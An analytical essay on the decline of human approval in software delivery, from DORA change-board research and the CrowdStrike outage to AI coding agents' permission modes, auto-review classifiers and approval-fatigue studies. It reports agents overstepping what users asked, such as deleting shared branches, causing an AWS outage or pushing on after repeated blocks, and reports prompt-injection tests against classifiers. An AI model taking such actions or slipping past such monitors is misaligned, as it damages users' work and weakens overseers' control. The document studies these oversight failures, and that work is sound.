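In the most automated pipelines, a change that passes its tests goes straight to users. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme, surveys people who build and run software. In its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), 69% of the best-performing group had automated deployment to the live system, compared with 17% of the worst-performing. These figures overstate how many had dropped approval, since a person may still start an automated deployment.

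### How manual steps became automatic

Most programs depend on packages of code that other people maintain. Tools such as Dependabot and Renovate check for new versions of these packages and propose each update for the team to review. The proposals are frequent and mostly dull, so many teams let the tool merge updates automatically once the tests pass, often starting with those whose version number marks them as minor. This brings in security fixes sooner. But the package's maintainer chooses the version number, so that choice can determine whether anyone on the team reads the change. The tests offer limited protection because they check that the product still works, and it may still work with a malicious update.

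Terraform, a tool that creates, changes and deletes servers and databases to match a written description, normally lists the changes it is about to make and waits for the user to type "yes". The `-auto-approve` option skips this step. Automated pipelines need such an option because nobody is there to type "yes", and it does little harm if someone has already read the list. But once the option is in a script, it applies to every later run, including one that would delete a database. Settings that let AI agents skip permission prompts carry a similar risk.

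Organisations also exempt whole categories of change from their approval boards. Large ones can make dozens or even hundreds of changes a day, too many for a weekly meeting, according to O'Reilly's *Optimizing change management (phase 3)*. At 100 changes a day, a two-hour weekly meeting would allow about 14 seconds per change. Organisations usually respond by approving routine, low-risk changes in advance. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* supports separating changes by risk, because reviewers who must look at everything have less time for the dangerous ones. But the exemption works only if changes are labelled correctly, and the person who labels a change as minor is often the one who wants to release it.

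To find delays, DORA suggests measuring the percentage of changes that need manual approval, separately for low, medium and high risk. A company that kept these figures for several years could also see how much human approval had declined, provided its definition of "low risk" stayed the same.

### Whether approval boards prevent failures

The 2019 DORA survey is the best-known evidence against assuming that approval makes software changes safer. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the worst-performing group. The survey also found no link between formal approval and a lower change failure rate, the percentage of changes that degrade service and need a repair.

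DORA argues that slow approval encourages teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier. It also argues that people far removed from a change may not understand its effects. It recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests and monitoring to catch what the reviewer misses.

The second finding matters more for safety than the first. DORA ranked teams partly by how quickly and how often they released software, so an approval step that did nothing except cause delay would still push a team towards the bottom group. The failure rate is a more direct measure, but even there the evidence has several weaknesses:

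- Almost 1,000 people answered, and they estimated their own organisations' results.
- DORA recruited through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass the survey on, so it mostly reached organisations already familiar with the methods DORA favours.
- The survey took place at one point in time and can show only correlation. DORA itself notes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, which could hide a benefit by making boards most common where failures were already frequent.
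- The failure rate gives a brief slowdown the same weight as a disaster, so it would barely register a board that prevented one catastrophe every few years.

In the same report, DORA also describes earlier research as finding heavy approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which, read literally, means that approval went with fewer failures. This is probably a mistake, because in the next paragraph DORA reports no such benefit and calls that result consistent with earlier research. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, the 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, also found no correlation between outside approval and failure rates.

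The same article quotes a finding by Britain's financial regulator that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some firms' boards rejected none in 2019. A record like this, or like that of an AI agent whose permissions only ever grow, could reflect careful preparation or a review process that can't reject anything. Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes a separate survey in which sending every change to a board was not linked to better availability or fewer failures, while effective change management overall was strongly linked to availability. Together these findings are good evidence against sending every change to a distant committee, but much weaker evidence against having a person check the riskiest ones.

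DORA's figures also show that quick recovery from failures took the place of advance approval at the fastest companies. The best group released software 208 times as often as the worst, and each change was one-seventh as likely to fail, so the best group had roughly 30 times as many failed changes. But it also restored service about 2,600 times faster, so its users would still have spent far less time without a working product. Quick recovery can replace approval only where the company can undo the damage, which it cannot do after a data leak.

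### AI-written code and the reviewers who remain

In 2025, DORA renamed its annual report *State of AI-assisted Software Development*. Among its nearly 5,000 respondents, AI use was associated with faster but less stable software delivery. RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's estimate that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report more instability. This is still a correlation in survey answers. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to a growing volume of changes passing through weak controls, such as poor automated testing.

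AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes that Spotify merges each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity in response. Teams described pressure on their reviewers in a report by the software company JetBrains, which Pogorelec covers in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026).

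Peer review was DORA's replacement for the approval board, and it is now becoming the slow step. *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), a conference talk by DORA's Nathen Harvey, presents code review as one of the bottlenecks that engineering leaders need to move beyond. But *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a DevOps Paradox podcast summary of a DORA report from May 2026, includes strong reviews among the things organisations need to keep AI from multiplying their existing problems. The 2019 survey doesn't show how much review to keep. It supported dropping the board on the assumption that a colleague would still read each change, so a company can't use it as evidence for dropping peer review too.

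### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a security program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program through a staged rollout, in which a change goes to a small group first and spreads further only if nothing goes wrong. But it sent "Rapid Response Content", which defines the suspicious behaviour the sensor looks for, to all customers at once. It released this content 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*.

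| | Sensor software | Content before the outage | Content after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Automated and manual tests of each version | An automatic validity check of each update, and a stress test when a new type of content was introduced | Tests of each new item as well as each type |
| First recipients | CrowdStrike's own staff, then early adopters | All customers | A small test group, then successively larger ones |
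| Customer's choice | The latest version, or one or two versions older | No comparable choice | Separate schedules for groups of computers, or a fixed version |

The fault had been in place since February, when sensor version 7.11 introduced a new type of content for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch had no effect as long as the content accepted any value for the 21st input, because the sensor then did not need to read it. All the test cases accepted any value, as did the first four items that CrowdStrike released, in March and April.

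On 19 July the company released two more items, one of which required a specific value for the 21st input. The validity check passed it because the check was also written for 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes, it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers (Dark Reading, *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates*). Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed again each time they restarted, and technicians had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July.

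CrowdStrike had relied on the March stress test, the validity check and the success of earlier releases when it released the July items. Those earlier releases had not used the 21st input, so their success was not evidence about it. A person approving a dozen updates a day would probably have missed the mismatch too. Running the new item on a few Windows computers would very likely have exposed it, so the case supports DORA's preference for tests over sign-offs.

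CrowdStrike had separated the two kinds of update by format. It still accurately describes the content as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". But the sensor read that data inside the kernel, so a bad file could do as much damage as bad code. Customers could not protect themselves by keeping their sensors one version behind, because they still received the same content as everyone else. Those who did so may have thought they had more control over updates than they did.

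CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also began treating content updates "as code", an executive told CRN. The same executive told a US House subcommittee that the company now releases content gradually, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Overhauls Testing and Rollout Procedures to Avoid System Crashes*. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can keep their computers on a chosen content version, and that the sensor can detect repeated crashes and switch the computer into a safe mode. These accounts come from the company, which has an interest in reassuring its customers.

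Delaying content updates also leaves customers' computers without the newest detections for longer. A hospital might reasonably update its office computers at once and its critical systems some hours later.

### How staged rollout limits a failure

In the staged process that CrowdStrike adopted, a new item goes first to a small test group, called a canary. If it causes no trouble there, the company releases it to a series of larger groups, called rings. After each release, the company waits and collects data on crashes, false alarms and slow performance. If the data show a problem, the company stops the rollout and restores the previous version.

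If CrowdStrike had stopped after sending the July update to 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. That would still have been a serious incident, which is why updates are tested before they go to the first ring, or group of computers. A bad result in one ring then keeps the update out of the next without a meeting.

Staging works best for faults that are common and appear quickly. If a fault affects one computer in 10,000, a first group of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including an affected machine. A short wait between stages can miss a fault that appears only at the end of the month. The first group must also use the new feature, and in Knight Capital's faulty deployment it probably did not. Restoring the old program also does not restore customer records that the new one has deleted.

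### How an error budget freezes releases

Staged rollout checks one release at a time, while an error budget counts the failures from all releases together. The company sets a service level objective, a target such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. The remaining 0.1% is the budget, and the team may keep releasing changes until it has used the budget up. Google's *Embracing Risk* presents this as a way to settle a standing dispute between developers, who are judged by how fast they ship, and reliability engineers, who are judged by how rarely the service fails.

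*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for a fictional game service. If the service has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts every release except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. The freeze ends when the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation.

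Suppose the service receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, spread evenly, which is about 1,488 an hour. A 99.9% target allows 1,000 errors. Ordinary background faults use up 500 of them, the same proportion as in a set of scenarios from Google Cloud. The team then releases a version that fails 20% of requests. The result depends on how quickly the team rolls it back:

| | Rollback after 30 minutes | Rollback after 2 hours |
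|---|---|---|
| Requests during the fault | 744 | 2,976 |
| Errors from the release | 149 | 595 |
| Background errors | 500 | 500 |
| Total, with 1,000 allowed | 649 | 1,095 |
| Share of budget used by the incident | 15% | 60% |
| Result | Releases continue | Investigation and freeze |

In the second case, the 595 errors stay in the count for four weeks. If the background rate doesn't improve, the freeze lasts about that long, so the team has a strong reason to speed up rollback and fix the ordinary faults.

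The example policy counts data changes as releases, so a freeze would have covered content updates like CrowdStrike's. But an error budget restricts a team only after something has gone wrong. CrowdStrike's earlier updates had caused no failures, so the budget would have been full and the policy would not have prevented the July outage.

The error budget also works only if people honour it, and Google acknowledges that this requires giving reliability engineers the authority to stop a launch. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a drastic last resort and lists gentler measures to try first, such as agreeing to spend more of the team's time on reliability. A team that keeps running out of budget may also loosen the target, which Google considers legitimate because excessive reliability slows development. If the team moves from 99.9% to 99.8%, the allowance doubles, permitting 1,000 more errors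 than before, and the two-hour fault no longer triggers a freeze. A series of such adjustments could repeat what NASA did with its turbine blades, unless someone compares the current target with the original one.

Both controls respond only to what the company measures, usually crashes, errors and delays. An update that removed a confirmation screen might reduce all of these because users have one less step. It would then pass through every ring without using any of the error budget, even though users had lost their chance to stop a mistake.

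## AI coding agents: how asking permission stopped being the default

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files, runs commands and connects to other services. Anthropic says its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In February 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they had changed its settings. By the end of September, new sessions normally began in auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks actions in the user's place, sorting them into acceptable and risky.

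### From permission prompts to auto mode

With its original settings, Claude Code asked permission before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Users could reduce the prompts by choosing "don't ask again" or saving allow rules, or turn them off by starting the program with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag. They could also use a sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because users must configure it for each new capability and tasks that need the network break the isolation.

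Anthropic introduced auto mode as a compromise between constant prompts and none, and made it the default in stages during 2026:

- In the week of 23 March it released a research preview, listed in Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026). Only Team plans had access, and an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Users also had to enable it with a flag. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended isolated environments.
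- Later that spring, Anthropic dropped the flag.
- In the week of 18 May, Anthropic added the Pro plan.
- In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) offered auto mode through three cloud providers to customers who opted in. In July, Anthropic removed the need to opt in.
- Also in July, Anthropic renamed the mode that asks about each action from "default" to "Manual".
- On 14 August auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, a change announced a week earlier in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).
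- On 25 and 28 September, Anthropic extended the new default to terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and provider.
- On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would follow the next week.

The changes before August made auto mode easier to choose, but users who didn't choose a mode still got permission prompts. Since August, they have started in auto mode instead. Users who had saved a different default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data still start in Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. In the settings file, Manual mode is still named `default`, which has been misleading since August.

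### How auto mode decides

Auto mode passes each action through three tiers and stops at the first one that settles it:

1. Claude Code allows tools that cannot change anything, such as searching files, and actions that match the user's own allow rules. It suspends very broad rules, such as one approving every Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the later check.
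2. It allows file edits inside the project folder. Programmers normally keep a history of these files, so they can review the edits afterwards.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast check outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. The classifier reads the user's messages and the action itself, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot use them to get an action approved.

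Auto mode also has to check whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode is meant to block such a command, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

When an action is blocked, Claude is told why and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return.

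Anthropic published error rates for an early version:

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send out sensitive data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

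The second check reduces false alarms from 85 to four per 1,000 harmless actions, but lets through more of the dangerous ones. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 real cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Staff had either refused these actions or flagged them later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the change's history, or treat one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. A saved allow rule can also permit actions the user didn't mean to approve.

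These figures are for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since moved it to Sonnet 5 by default and changed many of its rules, so the current rates could be better or worse.

### How users had already loosened the controls

Many users had stopped approving each action before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

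Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to monitoring them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts more weight on how small the rise in interruptions was.

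The study gives some support to Anthropic's view, since people who interrupt an agent must be paying some attention. But a turn that doesn't stop for approval can contain more work, which gives users more to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions do not show that users would catch a dangerous command in time.

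The longest turns also grew longer between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so anyone tracking only the median would have missed the change. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled.

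By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands, according to figures Anthropic released with the August announcement. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for tools such as Python, which are almost as permissive because a Python program can do nearly anything a shell command can. Anthropic does not specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

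Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, where bypassing the checks is much safer. Even so, the default was a poor guide to how people used the product. Users had changed one setting at a time themselves, so no release note recorded the overall change. This resembles the practical drift that Snook found among military units.

### A tested decision with a low benchmark

Anthropic made the August change deliberately, announcing it in advance, publishing its reasons and test results, and letting users and administrators choose another mode. The company also had a commercial interest in the change, since business customers using auto mode completed about 25% more proposed code changes.

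The company wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. This supports the claim that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user, but a classifier that caught only 20% would also have beaten the testers. A benchmark based on how people currently behave becomes easier to meet as they become less attentive.

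In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic acknowledges that the mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But the default is the same for those changes as for routine work, so a careful user has to remember to switch modes.

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and Anthropic does not say how many sessions it examined.

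Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier against synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, which makes it less likely that it had only fixed the examples it was given.

Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, tried to mislead agents with hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks bypassed, so the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's protection.

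None of these tests measured how well people supervise an agent once the prompts are gone. In its February study, Anthropic stressed that users need to be able to intervene when it matters, but the August results include no interruption rates for auto mode and no figures on how quickly users notice a mistake.

Auto mode may reduce another form of oversight, Claude's clarifying questions. The February study found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic called these stops an important kind of oversight, but it says auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without them. Some of the questions were probably unnecessary, but others would have let the user correct a misunderstanding.

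Less published evidence supports the October extension to other Claude apps. Anthropic says it used its findings to improve auto mode across its products, but the test results cover only Claude Code. The other apps can do different kinds of harm. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude has been able since July to send email and change calendars through Microsoft 365 if an organisation's administrators allow it. An email that a customer has read is harder to undo than a change to a file, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version.

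### Many small changes after the switch

Auto mode kept changing after it became the default. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code lists dozens of changes in a typical week, some loosening the controls and others tightening them.

On 3 November, for example, Anthropic added a prompt that appeared before a command sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later it replaced the prompt with an automatic refusal of one narrow type of command, so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop. The same release raised the number of messages a desktop app session could send to the user's other sessions before waiting for the user to type again from 10 to 20.

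That release also affected mods, which are plugins that change how Claude Code behaves. In auto mode, mods that Claude writes can now turn on without the user's approval. Tools that a mod uses no longer cause a permission prompt, even if the user has written a rule requiring one. Rules that forbid an action still apply, as do an organisation's policies.

Other changes restored some control. In September, Anthropic made certain read-only and sandboxed commands also wait for the classifier. Late that month it made auto mode the default for some runs with no user present, but a later version returned those runs to Manual. In Manual mode with no user present, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged approval in advance. The reversal is a good sign that Anthropic's review process can also reduce an agent's autonomy.

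Comparing the early design with the documentation from late November gives a better picture of the cumulative change:

| Situation in auto mode | Early design | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending code straight to a project's main branch | Blocked | Allowed, unless another rule applies |
| Too many blocks with no user present | The run ends | The action fails, but the run continues |
| First attempt to read a file outside the project | Allowed | Produces a prompt in interactive sessions |
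| Built-in rules on what to block | More than 20 | More than 40 entries |

The growth from 20 to 40 rules is only a rough sign of tightening, because the two lists may divide the same prohibitions differently. The second row is a clearer sign of loosening. Anthropic originally described the limit on repeated blocks as protection against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user would not want, but an unattended agent can now reach the limit and go on trying other methods.

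Even the bypass mode used to ask for permission before running commands that would delete critical folders, such as the user's entire home folder. Since version 2.1.311, users have been able to turn off that prompt too, with a setting whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY". Anthropic recommends the setting only for isolated environments whose contents the user doesn't mind losing.

### Defaults in other agents

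Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on its sandbox. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), by default Codex can read files anywhere, can write only in its working folder and a temporary folder, and has no network access. It asks for approval before going beyond those limits.

Until April 2026, users chose between this arrangement and Full Access, which removed the prompts and most of the oversight. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate AI agent answers the requests. Codex then stops to wait for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests. As with change advisory boards, a high approval rate alone doesn't show how good the reviewer is.

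If the reviewing agent refuses, Codex has to find a much safer method or ask the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. Changing who approves exceptions is less risky if the agent remains confined the rest of the time. In Claude Code, the sandbox and auto mode are separate settings, so a user can run auto mode without the sandbox.

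In May 2026, the user still answered Codex's approval requests by default (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*). In August, OpenAI made it easier to let a reviewing agent answer instead by adding a flag, `--approve-for-me`, that works without a change to the settings file. The same release removed the older `--full-auto` flag (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). A later version tightened the sandbox, which now blocks a request when it cannot determine whether the rules permit it.

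Trajectory Labs also tested Codex. About 19% of its attempts succeeded with Full Access, compared with about 6% with the reviewing agent. Anthropic commissioned this comparison with its competitor OpenAI, which has since updated the feature.

Since November 2025, users of Claude in Chrome, which acts on websites, have been able to approve a plan and let Claude carry it out without further questions, as long as it stays within the plan. Users may give a plan more attention than a stream of prompts. In Claude Code, they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. In September, however, Anthropic removed the extension's own check of each site for cases where Claude Code controls the browser in auto mode and the classifier has approved the action.

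Anthropic also sells Managed Agents, which customers set up themselves. Since November, the setup assistant has applied a policy labelled "Judge risky actions" to each new agent's built-in tools. Customers have to ask for the tools to run without checks. This default protects people who never think about permissions, though a model rather than a person judges the risk.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

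Changing a default does not cancel permissions people granted earlier. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents and found 44 in which access or authority given for one purpose spread to other activities, including 28 in which the agent was working with high autonomy. The researchers describe permissions that stay in force after the original conditions have changed, because nobody renews, narrows or withdraws them.

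The cases include more than coding agents. Users had allowed Apple's assistant Siri to listen for a spoken trigger. Apple paid $95 million, without admitting liability, to settle claims that Siri also recorded other conversations and passed data to advertisers.

The two-person rule depended on an engineer making one of the decisions, but in the AWS outage the coding agent Kiro made it instead. According to Wang and colleagues, the outage was at least the second such disruption within months, and the review requirements became stricter only afterwards.

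How long a permission lasts depends partly on the choices a product offers. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the current session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Claude Code's saved allow rules remain until someone removes them. When Claude first tries to read a file outside the project, the user can allow all such reads without being asked again. In September Anthropic added an option to allow one read and be asked again next time.

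A prohibition given in conversation can be less durable than a saved permission. If a user tells Claude not to publish any code yet, the classifier treats the instruction as a reason to block publishing. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. An allow rule stays in the settings file. Anthropic recommends a saved deny rule for anything that must not happen, because its software enforces those rules regardless of what the model does.

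Old allow rules can also return when a user is trying to be careful. Auto mode suspends the broadest ones without deleting them, so they apply again when the user leaves the mode. A programmer might switch to Manual before delicate work, expecting to approve every command. If an old rule allows all Python programs, Claude can run them without asking the programmer and without a classifier checking them, so the programmer has less protection against a harmful program than in auto mode.

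## Why people stop checking while the approval step remains

A product can keep every permission prompt and still lose most of the protection the prompts used to provide. Users still see each request and can refuse it, but they may no longer read it or know enough to judge it. Approval fatigue is the best-known cause. People also check less carefully when faults are rare or when a system has worked well for a long time. Once they stop doing the work themselves, they lose the skills they need to check it.

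### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

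Besides the overall detection rates, 13.6% for the testers and 89% for auto mode, Anthropic published how often each caught a command that the other let through. This is enough to work out the full overlap:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers had caught 13.6% of the commands that auto mode allowed, they would have added about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, which makes a second check less useful. Even the gain of six assumes that the testers would have stayed as attentive if they knew a classifier was also checking.

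Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have approved quickly from the start.

The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. The testers had no project of their own at risk and may have guessed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer protecting a company's database has more reason to read a command before approving it. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care, and a real mistake may be harder to spot than a command chosen to look dangerous.

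The experiment also can't show how well careful reviewers do. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing the dangerous command, or one tester in seven may notice such commands nearly every time. The results would look the same either way, because each tester saw only one. The difference matters to careful users because, as the programmer Simon Willison points out, auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. A reviewer who caught half of those would have raised the combined total caught to 995, or 94%.

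### Rare dangers among routine requests

People did much better in three other recent tests, in which a larger share of the requests should have been refused. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

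| Test | Share of requests that deserved refusal | Share of those that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| Wauters | About 34% | About 66% |
| Anthropic | One request per session | 14% |

These tests differ in other ways besides rarity. Players of the game knew they were looking for threats. Some of Yan's unrequested actions were mild, and 88% of participants who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Laboratory research isolates the effect of rarity better. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, a task similar to screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

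Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but it is hard to judge from this rate how carefully they check, because dangerous commands are rare. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others about how they handle agents' requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that the agent lost its speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Developers are probably less careful than these answers suggest, since few people like to admit that they don't read what they approve.

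Developers who carefully review an agent's code can still be careless about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards cannot make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

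Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This is a reason to doubt that warnings alone will make people review actions more carefully, though it doesn't show that knowing about problems makes them less careful.

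### What makes a request worth reading

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts, partly because they may turn down a safe plan when they prefer another approach. But the gap also suggests that people will engage with an agent's questions when they have something to gain. A plan is written in ordinary language, and rejecting it lets the user redirect the work before the agent has spent time on it, whereas reading a routine command usually just delays the user.

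Many prompts also leave out facts the user needs to make the decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

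Players in Wauters's game missed only 11.7% of plainly destructive commands, but 64.7% of players approved `npm run analyze`, the threat they missed most often. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that this script would send data to an outside server, but the players probably didn't read it.

Sometimes the danger depends on what the agent did several steps earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks to send the file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to refuse. The researchers tested four kinds of prompt, each with 20 volunteers:

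| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

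Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising that information could be due to chance. Neither of the last two prompts did better than the other when the danger depended on several linked steps.

The best prompt also took twice as long to answer as the ordinary one. At 100 requests a day, answering it would take 55 minutes instead of 27, so a company could use it only if its agent asked less often. Because volunteers knew from experience that many requests were unsafe, the study does not show whether a better prompt would hold people's attention when nearly every request is harmless.

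Developers check requests more carefully when the stakes seem higher. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they did so when a request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% when it was unexpected. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line lists of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands. Together with the prompt experiment, these findings support asking for approval rarely, about consequential actions, and stating what will happen.

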